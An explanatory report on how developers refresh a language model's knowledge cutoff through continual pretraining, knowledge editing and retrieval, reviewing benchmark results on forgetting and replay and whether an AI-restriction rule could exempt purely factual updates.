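# Updating a language model's knowledge without adding skills: evidence from continual pretraining and knowledge editing, and whether a ban could exempt it

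## Knowledge cutoffs and the question of an exemption

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its training data includes little or no text from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 has no information about who won an election that September unless the question includes the result or the model can look it up. Developers can move the cutoff later by training the model further on newer text, but some proposals to restrict AI would prohibit or cap that training. Whether such a rule could exempt factual updates depends on how far developers can add knowledge to a model without also adding skills.

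A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to predict what text comes next. Developers set these weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for that model. The formula does not distinguish facts from skills. Knowing the name of a new prime minister and knowing the usual way to factor a quadratic both make some next token easier to predict, so training stores both in the same weights.

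Post-training then uses worked examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It also teaches the model habits such as declining questions about recent events. The weights normally stay fixed after that. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for instance, describes every Claude model ID as a pinned snapshot.

### What a cutoff date measures

Developers usually publish one cutoff date, but a model has several. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a cutoff of 30 April 2026, although according to OpenAI's summary, the web crawl ran to about May and some data arrived as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. Anthropic publishes two dates: a training data cutoff, and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. People keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards, so the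 last months before a collection date always have less coverage, which probably explains part of the gap.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's behaviour points to, which can differ from the date its developer reports. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's version each model predicted best. The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia from 2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Web archives collected in 2023 contain many old copies of pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ by a few characters. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, matched their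 stated Wikipedia date because the Pile's makers had included that copy three times; without the repeats, the effective cutoff became earlier. So new pages move a model's cutoff only if they outweigh the old versions of the same pages.

Later tests use questions instead. For *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the events happened. They graded the answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find dates where the average score drops. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may mark separate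 stages of training, with a first pretraining run on data up to early 2023 and more selective updates later.

That reading needs some caution. At least eleven models from nine developers show a first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. A shared quirk of the questions, or of the web after that date, would explain this at least as well as nine matching training schedules. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a model can refuse a question even when its weights contain the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half the questions in its middle period.

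*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Guessing would score 25%. The paper fits each model's accuracy with a high plateau, a slope and a low plateau, and dates the boundary to the first month of the low plateau. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell within a single month, from 37.0% on questions about January 2025 to 27.2% on those about February. The accuracy of its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, began to fall with questions about October 2025 and reached the low plateau only with those about June 2026. The boundary also varied by subject. It was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic policy.

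| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
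| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Official cutoff dates can be too early as well as too late. GPT-5.6 Sol had some knowledge from the months after its official cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already raised this possibility for people who test models on predicting the future, and it accepts only the release date as a strict upper bound. An exemption for "facts later than the cutoff" would have to specify which of these dates it means, and for some models they are more than a year apart.

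### Four ways to keep a model current

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights and repeats the whole training process with newer text. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model. Retraining is the most expensive way to update a model, and in *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) ruled it out for routine updates because of the cost. A developer who pays for a new pretraining run also tends to change the model's design, the mix of text and the post-training, so the result has many differences besides a later cutoff and would ordinarily be called a new model.

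Continual pretraining keeps training a model's existing weights on new text, with the same next-word objective. It takes less compute than training from scratch because the model keeps most of what it has learned. In *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of updating methods, Wang, Stoll and colleagues rate it as suited to large bodies of text but weak on precise control, since the developer chooses the text but not which weights change. The well-known hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge or abilities. Zhang and colleagues warn of a "butterfly effect" on other knowledge and skills when the training is unconstrained. Pęzik and colleagues say major updates to a released model are rare because of that risk and because retraining large models is impractical.

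Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time. Given weights θ, an editor looks for a small change Δθ such that a model with weights θ + Δθ gives the new answer about that fact and the old answers about everything else. Some methods train a second network to predict Δθ. Others find the layers that store the fact and change the weights there. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists four things to check after an edit: that the new answer appears, that it survives rephrasing of the question, that unrelated answers stay the same, and that the model can reason from the new fact. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) uses editing to stop models from recommending functions that a software library has retired.

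The last way leaves the weights unchanged. A search engine or database finds the relevant text, the system puts it in the prompt, and the model answers from it. A rule about training would not cover this method because it involves no training, and it works even on models whose weights the user cannot see. But somebody or something has to notice that a lookup is necessary. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fails in programming. When a model's weights contain no trace of a change to a library, the model writes the same call as before, the call often still runs, and nothing triggers a search.

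### Fact and skill in a new library release

Programming also illustrates the distinction on which an exemption would rest. A library is a package of ready-made functions that other programs can use, and its interface, or API, is the set of those functions and the inputs each one takes. Suppose that after a model's cutoff, the maintainers of a popular library put out a new release in which they rename one function, give another an extra input, and change the order in which a program should call several functions.

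The function's new name is a fact. It can be stated in a sentence, but a person could learn it only by reading it or seeing the new code. Writing a working program with the new release is a skill, since it carries over to problems that aren't in the release notes. Knowing how the new interface is used falls between the two. Documentation can describe it, mostly through examples, but programmers can show they know it only by using the interface.

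Researchers have built tests at each of these points. Cipollone and colleagues have three, on the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The model must name a function from its description, state the inputs it takes in a given version, and fill in a missing call in real code. Between 33% and 71% of the functions they tracked had appeared, disappeared or changed their inputs across the versions covered. At the skill end, the UpdatedAPI test in *Generative Compilation* (2026) removes the function bodies from 30 Rust programs, each of which depends on a library change made after the model's cutoff. The model has to rewrite the file, and the result must pass tests when it runs. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) paired invented changes to functions with programming problems that need them, because real changes might already have been in the training text.

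One result from these tests suggests that a model's general ability can rise without its knowledge becoming less stale. Cipollone and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 35 to 397 billion parameters. The larger ones scored higher throughout, but as the library versions got newer, all three models' scores fell at nearly the same rate. Because the tests compared models of different sizes and didn't update any of them, they leave open whether training on the new release would reduce staleness without changing general ability.

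Having the fact does not guarantee the skill, either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries, with a note about each change in the prompt. On average, 74.64% of the programs made at least some use of the change, and only 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, that figure rose to 66.36%. The models were small or old, CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini among them, and current ones would surely do better. But the common errors, giving functions the wrong inputs and assuming they had behaviour they don't have, are failures of the middle kind of knowledge.

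The gap can be wider when the fact is trained into the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes small models trained on the interface of cyclopts, a library of 67 functions and classes that is newer than their original training data. After training on bare listings of each function's inputs, a model with 4 billion parameters had memorised the text but answered only 2.7% of direct questions about it. An easier test, which only checks whether the right name gets the highest probability among the candidates, did show learning. Models of three sizes scored between 14.3% and 19.2% on it before the training and between 28.6% and 37.9% after, where chance was 10.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same test fell from 25.0% to 17.9% for Python's standard library, which it had learned in pretraining.

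Even an update as innocuous as a list of names can leave a model that has stored the list, can barely use it, and is worse at something else. A refresh that programmers would want needs the middle kind of knowledge. The obvious source for it is worked code that uses the new release, but models also learn programming from worked code. In their survey, Wang and colleagues assign factual updates to continual pretraining and new skills to later training stages, yet they also credit continual pretraining with producing Code Llama and other models that beat general-purpose ones of similar size at programming. A regulator therefore can't tell much from the name of the method about which kind of update took place.

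### Why updates come into question

Some proposals, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaign group ControlAI, aim to stop AI systems from improving themselves or building stronger successors. Such improvement can come from many small changes to an existing model's weights as well as from one large training run, so anyone writing a rule against it has to decide how to treat further training. Further training includes a refresh, meaning a weight update whose stated purpose is only to add or correct facts from after the cutoff.

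Past product updates have changed knowledge and skills together. OpenAI's January 2025 update to GPT-4o moved the model's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, according to Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use*. OpenAI said the update also improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and programming, according to The Decoder. That gain may not have come from the newer text, because a developer can include new post-training in the same update. A user or inspector who saw only the finished model could not tell where the gain came from.

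Whether an exemption could work comes down to three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

- Do measured abilities stay put when a developer updates facts? Experiments can answer this by running the same tests before and after an update.
- Can a method confine the change to facts, through the choice of text or the choice of weights? Steady scores in one experiment would not establish that, since gains and losses may happen to cancel, or the tests may miss the ability that moved.
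- Can a rule tell the two apart? Even a developer with a clean method would have to prove to an outsider that they had used it, and a developer who wanted a stronger model would have every reason to call the update a refresh.

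## How a rolling update run works

An update has to leave unchanging facts alone, replace outdated ones and add new ones. Jang, Ye and colleagues built a benchmark on this split in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021). For example, Barack Obama's birthplace will not change, a footballer's club changes when he transfers, and the winner of an election after the cutoff is new to the model. They took T5, a model with 737 million weights and no training text later than May 2020, and trained it on 221,779 more recent news articles, making four passes over them. They tested the model before and after the update by having it fill in blanks in sentences about each kind of fact.

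The outcome was discouraging. T5's score on outdated facts rose from 1.6% to 10.2%, but its score on unchanging facts fell from 24.2% to 12.9%. Jang and colleagues expressed the exchange as a ratio:

points lost on unchanging facts / (points gained on outdated facts + points gained on new facts)

The plain update had a ratio of 1.08, where zero would mean no forgetting. Replay, which mixes older text into the update, did worse, at 1.74. The best result, 0.28, came from freezing the encoder (the half of the network that processes the input) and training a small new encoder beside it. The ratio divides percentages from tests of very different sizes, so it doesn't count facts lost per fact gained. Updating more often also increased forgetting. When Jang and colleagues split a smaller set of articles into two updates, with the same total number of training steps, the score on unchanging facts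 ended at 9.4%, compared with 11.9% after a single update.

In *TiC-LM* (2025), Li, Armandpour and colleagues at the University of Washington and Apple updated language models 113 times in a row. They used 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, published roughly monthly with some gaps from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained each model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it once on each later release, in order, up to a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens. They ran more than 150 experiments on models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

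### One monthly cycle

The cycle begins with a new web crawl, from which software extracts the plain text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, a study of six models, that roughly 30–40% of the addresses in crawls from 2024 and 2025 had never been crawled before. The rest had been, and their pages may not have changed since.

Simple rules then remove pages in other languages and badly formed text, and another program removes near-copies. Li and colleagues removed copies only within each month. If the program compared a new page with last year's version, it could discard the page because most of the wording was the same, even if a few important facts had changed. An update needs such pages. They also tried removing copies across a ten-month window. In runs with replay, this made the models better at predicting Wikipedia facts but worse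 at predicting the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, perhaps because it removed some of the little relevant text there was.

Next comes the mixing of new and old text. Let Bₜ be the number of tokens in update t, and αₜ the share that comes from the new month. Then the update contains

- αₜBₜ tokens from month t, and
- (1 − αₜ)Bₜ / (t − 1) tokens from each earlier month.

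In the 440-billion-token runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens. With α at one half, about 1.46 billion of the last update's tokens came from July 2024 and 13 million from each of the 113 earlier months. Setting α to 1/t instead gives every month the same weight, so by the last update the new month supplies about 26 million tokens, less than 1% of that update's tokens.

Training on this mixture lowers the same next-token loss as in pretraining, here averaged per token. The learning rate η controls how far each training step moves the weights. By the end of pretraining it is very low, so the weights have nearly stopped moving, and an update has to raise it again to learn anything. The usual schedule climbs to a peak over a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve:

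η(s) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πs/S))

where s counts the steps after the warm-up and S is their total number. Li and colleagues used a peak of 0.003 for the initial training. For the updates the best peak was 0.0001, or 30 times lower. They also tried lowering the peak a little with each successive month.

Finally, the developer saves the weights, which become the starting point for the next month's update. For the 3-billion-weight model, all 113 updates of a 440-billion-token run took about 4,500 H100 chip-hours, or less than 40 minutes per update on the 64 chips used. A commercial-size model would need far more computing, and turning it into an assistant would also require post-training, which these experiments did not include.

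### Reading the table of regrets

A series of updates produces many models, and each one can be tested on text from every month. Let E(i, j) be the loss of the model updated through month i on unseen pages from month j. Some months are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtract E*(j), the loss on the same pages of a model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024. They call the difference regret:

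R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

A regret of 0.08 means that the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, is about 8% higher than the reference model's. A negative regret means that the updated model predicts that month's text better than the reference model does. The regrets form a table, with the model's date down the side and the text's date along the top, and three averages summarise it. The in-distribution score averages the diagonal, where the text comes from the latest month in the model's training. The backward score averages the cells for older text and measures forgetting. The forward score averages the cells for later text and measures how quickly the model becomes outdated.

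The table below gives these averages for the 3-billion-weight models in the 440-billion-token runs. Its last column is the final model's average accuracy on 22 general tasks. "Retrained" refers to seven models trained from scratch, about two years apart, each used until the next is ready.

| Method | Backward | In-distribution | Forward | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6 |
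| No replay, falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 | 48.8 |
| Replay, α = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 | 49.4 |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 | 50.1 |
| Replay, α = 1/2, falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3 |
| Penalty on moving important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 49.0 |
| Retrained | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6 |

Models trained without replay learned each new month best but forgot the most. Weighting all months equally nearly eliminated forgetting but included too little data from the new month. Setting α to one half was the best compromise. In the smaller 220-billion-token runs, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the in-distribution regret from 0.066 to 0.042 and increased the backward regret only from 0.022 to 0.024. Raising α to 0.9 cut the in-distribution regret further, to 0.029, but increased the backward regret to 0.039.

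Two other remedies are meant to limit forgetting without reusing old text. One adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier months, which reduced forgetting somewhat but also reduced new learning. The other penalises changes in the model's outputs since the previous month, and the model scored practically the same as with no remedy.

The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. In 220-billion-token runs without replay, the chosen peak of 0.0001 gave a backward regret of 0.072 and an in-distribution regret of 0.027. Lowering the peak to 0.00003 reduced backward regret to 0.060 but raised in-distribution regret to 0.042, while a peak of 0.001 was worse on both, at 0.197 and 0.083. Earlier work had recommended raising the learning rate again to about its original peak. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes models of 405 million and 10 billion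 weights that absorbed new text with little forgetting after developers did this and added a small amount of replay. Li and colleagues think their result differs because they made many small updates, while others made two or three big ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a low learning rate in the later training reduces forgetting and that replay makes a higher one safe, though the evidence comes only from tiny models with 6 million weights that learned English and then Spanish.

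The main result of *TiC-LM* is that rolling updates with replay and falling learning-rate peaks used 2.6 times less computation than the retrained series, nearly matched it on old text, and beat it on new text. The retrained series does poorly on new text because each of its models is used until it is up to two years out of date.

Rolling updates save tokens only when a developer wants a fresh model often. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, compared with 440 billion for the rolling run, but the last retrained model used only 220 billion. A rolling run with α at one half, which also used 220 billion tokens, still performed worse than that model. Someone who needed a single current model in July 2024 and had no earlier one to build on would have done better to train from scratch. But a developer who already has a model can update it for the next month with another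 2.9 billion tokens. Under a rule that counts computation, the result would therefore depend heavily on whether the rule counted each update or the whole chain.

### What the updates did to general ability

The 22 general tasks include answering school science questions and choosing a sensible continuation of a passage. The starting model, trained only on text from May 2013, averaged 48.5. After 113 updates and three times as much text again, the 3-billion-weight models averaged between 48.8 and 50.1. In the shorter runs, they averaged between 48.5 and 49.2. Repeat runs varied by about 0.3, so the best settings did produce a gain, but it was small given that the updates covered eleven years of web text.

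Li and colleagues also trained the starting model on the 113 later crawls at once. It reached 49.9, so training on the months one at a time probably didn't lower the scores much. The last retrained model reached 50.6 with half the tokens of the longer rolling runs. Li and colleagues suggest that it benefited from unrestricted access to all the data, or that starting on a single month left the rolling models at a lasting disadvantage.

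This is fairly encouraging for an exemption, since ordinary web text from later months brought the models up to date and barely changed their general scores. But the models were small, and the tasks test world knowledge and language understanding together, so they would not reliably detect gains in skills such as advanced programming. Li and colleagues also filtered the text only with simple rules, whereas a developer who wanted a stronger model would select the most instructive pages.

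Results on individual subjects also change while the average stays steady. *TiC-LM* includes tests on accepted answers from the question-and-answer sites Mathematics Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, which covers programming, and on the documentation of NumPy and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The figures below are in-distribution regrets for the 440-billion-token runs, and lower is better.

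| Text | No replay | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Replay helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt with Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Mathematics changes slowly, and the crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it. NumPy is also old, and models without replay got better at its documentation until about 2016, then gradually got worse. PyTorch came out only in 2016, so when every month was replayed equally, much of the text in each update was from before it existed. All four tests measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can solve a problem or write code that runs. Even so, α affects which subjects a model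 is good at as well as the dates of the text it trains on.

Replay makes an exemption harder to draft. With α at one half, half the tokens in a refresh are, by design, no newer than the previous update. A rule that admitted only text from after the cutoff would ban replay, which does the most to prevent forgetting. A rule that admitted old text would have to specify which text, because a developer could fill the replay half with mathematics and programming and still describe the purpose as retention.

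Replay mattered less for plain facts. Li and colleagues tested how well the models predicted proper names in Wikipedia passages, separating passages that had changed between monthly copies from those that had not. On changed passages, the in-distribution regret was 0.026 without replay and 0.029 with α at one half, both better than the retrained series at 0.035. Models often reached their best predictions of a month's passages years after training on that month's crawl. When Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs, they found that the web keeps repeating old facts, so a new crawl provides some replay of its own. That probably explains much of the difference from the heavy losses of 2021, when T5 saw only news articles, each of them several times. Jang and colleagues themselves identified repetition as a critical cause of forgetting. Li and colleagues found question-answering versions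 of their tests too noisy to use at this scale, so *TiC-LM* shows that the models came to expect the new names, but not that they could answer questions about them.

### Choosing what to replay

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) report a much less reassuring result in *When to Review*. They updated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell from 77.6% to 38.8% after a plain update. With 20% replay, drawn at random from the old text, it fell to 6.8%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 53.9% before the update, 44.3% after a plain update and 8.4% with random replay.

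These numbers come from one training run per condition, and Atreya and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell much less, from 57.5% to 50.0% with random replay. The model may therefore have lost less of its arithmetic ability than of its tendency to work through a problem and state an answer in the expected form. Raw web text contains little that would maintain that tendency. *TiC-LM* could not have detected this kind of damage, because its models had no post-training to lose. Whatever the cause, a refresh can drastically lower a measured skill without the developer intending it, and the post-training needed to restore that skill is itself a way of teaching skills.

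Their remedy schedules each training example, old or new, for review, as a flashcard program does. When an example comes due, the program uses the model's perplexity on it to grade recall. A poor grade brings the example back at the next step. Successive good grades set the gap to 1 step, then 6, and then multiply it by a factor that starts at 2.5 and changes with the grades. With the same 20% target for old text, the GSM8K score stayed at 76.7% and the BIG-Bench Hard score at 52.6%. The choice and timing of old examples evidently matter as much as their number.

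*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the share of old text during the run instead of fixing it. The method scores each old example by the model's current loss on it minus the loss before the update began, which directly measures forgetting. It scores each new example by the current loss minus the loss of a second model that has already trained fully on the new text, which measures how much is left to learn. Every batch takes the top-scoring half of the candidates, old and new together. All the old examples score zero at the start, so new text dominates, but old text fills more of each batch as forgetting sets in.

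They tested this on legal and German text, with models of 4 to 35 billion weights. On legal text, a 12-billion-weight model learned as much as with 10% fixed replay and forgot 43% less, as measured by loss on general text. Its average drop on ability tests was 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method requires an extra training run for the second model, plus the scoring. It is attractive for a refresh because an old example scores high only if the model has become worse at it. This kind of replay is meant to restore the model's earlier state, whereas fixed replay also keeps training the model on old material it never lost. Nobody appears to have tried the method yet on a sequence of dated crawls.

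The order of the new text can matter too. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) briefly continued pretraining Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on records about people. Each person's recent records stayed in date order, mixed with shuffled older ones. The model's accuracy on questions about the present that gave no date rose from 42% to 98%, and its general ability held. Later updates that overwrote a fact needed 1.8 times fewer steps than in a model trained on the same records in random order. Structured records are much tidier than web text, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

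### Years of updates

A developer who could refresh a model but not replace it would have to keep updating the same weights for years. Long chains of updates are feasible at small scale. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with models trained on text up to December 1999 and continued training them year by year to 2024. Nearly all of the resulting models outscored BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, on standard tests of language understanding.

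The worry with longer chains is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in the ability to learn anything new. It differs from forgetting, which concerns old material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they measured how fast a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. At first the larger models got faster, since the other languages helped. Eventually every model slowed down, and the smaller ones did so sooner. The number of 5-billion-token rounds T before the slowdown grew with the number of weights P roughly as

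T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

For a model with 1 billion weights, this formula predicts 360 rounds, or thirty years of monthly updates. That extrapolates well beyond the models used to derive the formula, and switching languages is a harsher change than moving from one month's web text to the next. But the count starts from untrained weights, and three small models also slowed down when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all the languages together from the start. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to count towards the limit. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights reaches the limit after about 9 trillion tokens, and some developers now use more than that before the first update. The slowdown was mild, a few per cent at most in the larger models, so it would make updates gradually less efficient long before it made them impossible.

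Little public information exists on whether commercial developers run rolling updates, how often, or with what share of old text. Alibaba does not publish a cutoff for its Qwen models, so Öncel and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. The best-documented recipes come from research models with a few billion weights, and an inspector could not assume that a company's rolling updates followed any of them.

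## What refreshing six models changed

*TiC-LM* left open whether updated models can answer questions about recent events. Öncel and colleagues tested this on released models in September 2026, measuring facts and general ability separately. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far on whether a refresh changes a model's other abilities.

Öncel and colleagues updated six models with public weights: OLMo2 with 1 and 7 billion weights, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma-3 with 1 billion. Gemma's cutoff is August 2024 and the others' is December 2023. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, and from crawls made between each model's cutoff and June 2025. One version used the 6 billion tokens with the highest educational scores, and another used 40 billion tokens with a slightly lower threshold.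 They added no older text. For each model they report the learning rate that worked best.

### Answering questions about the news

The questions came from Daily Oracle, a test that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* Each day, a language model reads several news articles and writes true/false and multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the articles. One asks in which state the second known US human case of bird flu would be reported by March 2024 (the answer is Texas). Öncel and colleagues used about 35,000 questions on events from 2020 to June 2025 and split them at each model's cutoff.

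They scored the answers with Macro-F1, which penalises a model for favouring one answer. The F1 score for the answer "yes" is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's yeses that are right and R is the share of true yeses it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all possible answers. A model that always said yes would get half of an evenly split set of yes/no questions right, but its Macro-F1 would be 0.33.

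The table shows how much each model's Macro-F1 changed. The last column covers extra questions about events that happened after the latest training text.

| Model | Original training tokens per weight | After cutoff | Before cutoff | Later than all training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.028 |
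| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |
| Mean | | +0.043 | +0.027 | +0.028 |

The first two means differ significantly from zero, although picking the best learning rate for each model makes significance more likely. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, the scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise. The researchers suggest that models with more original training per weight have less room to learn. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit that pattern, and with only six models the correlation is not significant.

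Some of the improvement was in how the models answered. On true/false questions from after the cutoff, Gemma's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Gemma had been favouring one answer, and the update reduced this bias.

None of the models could have read about the events in the last column, yet five of the six improved on those questions, and the average gain was about two-thirds of the gain on after-cutoff questions. Öncel and colleagues present this as evidence that the models did not just memorise pages, but it also suggests that much of the improvement was something other than recall of new facts. Dai and colleagues designed Daily Oracle to test forecasting, and many of its questions can be answered with an educated guess. Even before its update, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 64% of the true/false questions from after its cutoff.

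Öncel and colleagues also updated Llama-3.2-3B three times, on text from the first half of 2024, then the second half of 2024, then the first half of 2025. The first update raised its score on questions about early 2024 from 0.482 to 0.506, and on questions about early 2025, which it had not yet read about, from 0.507 to 0.566. The next two updates raised the early-2025 score only to 0.589. After all three, the model did about as well as one updated on all the text at once, and its score on questions from before the cutoff was practically unchanged.

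The models gained about as much on questions written from articles in the training text as on other questions. Training on 40 billion tokens instead of 6 billion helped only OLMo2-1B, and only slightly. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked, scores levelled off within the first third of training. If the models had mainly been storing facts, more text and more relevant text should have produced larger gains.

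The updated models may have learned background facts, such as who holds which office, that make later events easier to guess. They may also have become better at answering this kind of question. Guessing well about events a model hasn't read about is closer to a skill than to a fact, even if few regulators would worry about it at this level.

Models of this size can learn many more facts when the training is designed for it. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had Llama-3.1-8B write its own study material about a set of Wikipedia articles, including paraphrases, quizzes and links between facts. After training on about 4 billion words of this material, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in, the model answered 66% of obscure questions about the articles, up from 7%. Training repeatedly on the articles themselves raised the score only to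 16%. They mostly report tests of factual recall, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the training affected other skills.

### Answers gained and answers lost

An average can hide many individual changes, so Öncel and colleagues measured acquisition (the share of questions that went from wrong to right) and forgetting (the share that went from right to wrong). The figures for OLMo2-7B are as follows.

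| Questions | Acquisition | Forgetting | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, before cutoff | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 |
| True/false, after cutoff | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
| Multiple choice, before cutoff | 7.8% | 5.7% | +2.0 |
| Multiple choice, after cutoff | 11.8% | 6.0% | +5.8 |

So on true/false questions from after the cutoff, the model lost about one correct answer for every two wrong answers it corrected. The exact rates may be unreliable, because they don't match the paper's accuracy figures. In the first row, the rates give a net gain of 16.7 points, which should equal the rise in accuracy, but accuracy rises only 7 points, from 62% to 69%.

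Across 191 pairs of these rates, from different models, learning rates and sets of text, the best-fitting line was

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

Each extra answer gained therefore came with about 0.6 of an answer lost. Because of the constant, an update on this line has to correct at least 6.25% of the answers to break even. In practice, 82% of the combinations gained more answers than they lost. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link to how models store facts, in overlapping patterns of weights. Writing a new fact disturbs old ones, and ordinary training has no signal for which patterns to protect.

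Guessing is another possible explanation. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, worked out how much apparent forgetting it would cause:

forgetting by chance = (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. A model that answered true/false questions at random would appear to forget 25% of the answers and acquire another 25%. For OLMo2-7B on true/false questions from after the cutoff, the formula gives (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.63), or 17%. That is more than the 13.1% that Öncel and colleagues observed, and the formula also gives more than they observed in the other three rows.

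The formula probably overstates the effect because it assumes that a model guesses afresh each time, whereas real models often repeat their earlier guess. Still, the models may never have known many of the "forgotten" answers. Changes in the models' guesses would also make acquisition and forgetting rise together, even if no fact had overwritten another. The figure of 0.6 is therefore a poor estimate of how many facts a refresh destroys. A better estimate would need questions whose answers a model can't easily guess.

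### General ability

The thirteen general tasks are mostly short multiple-choice tests of school science, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, simple arithmetic and academic subjects. Every model's average score stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

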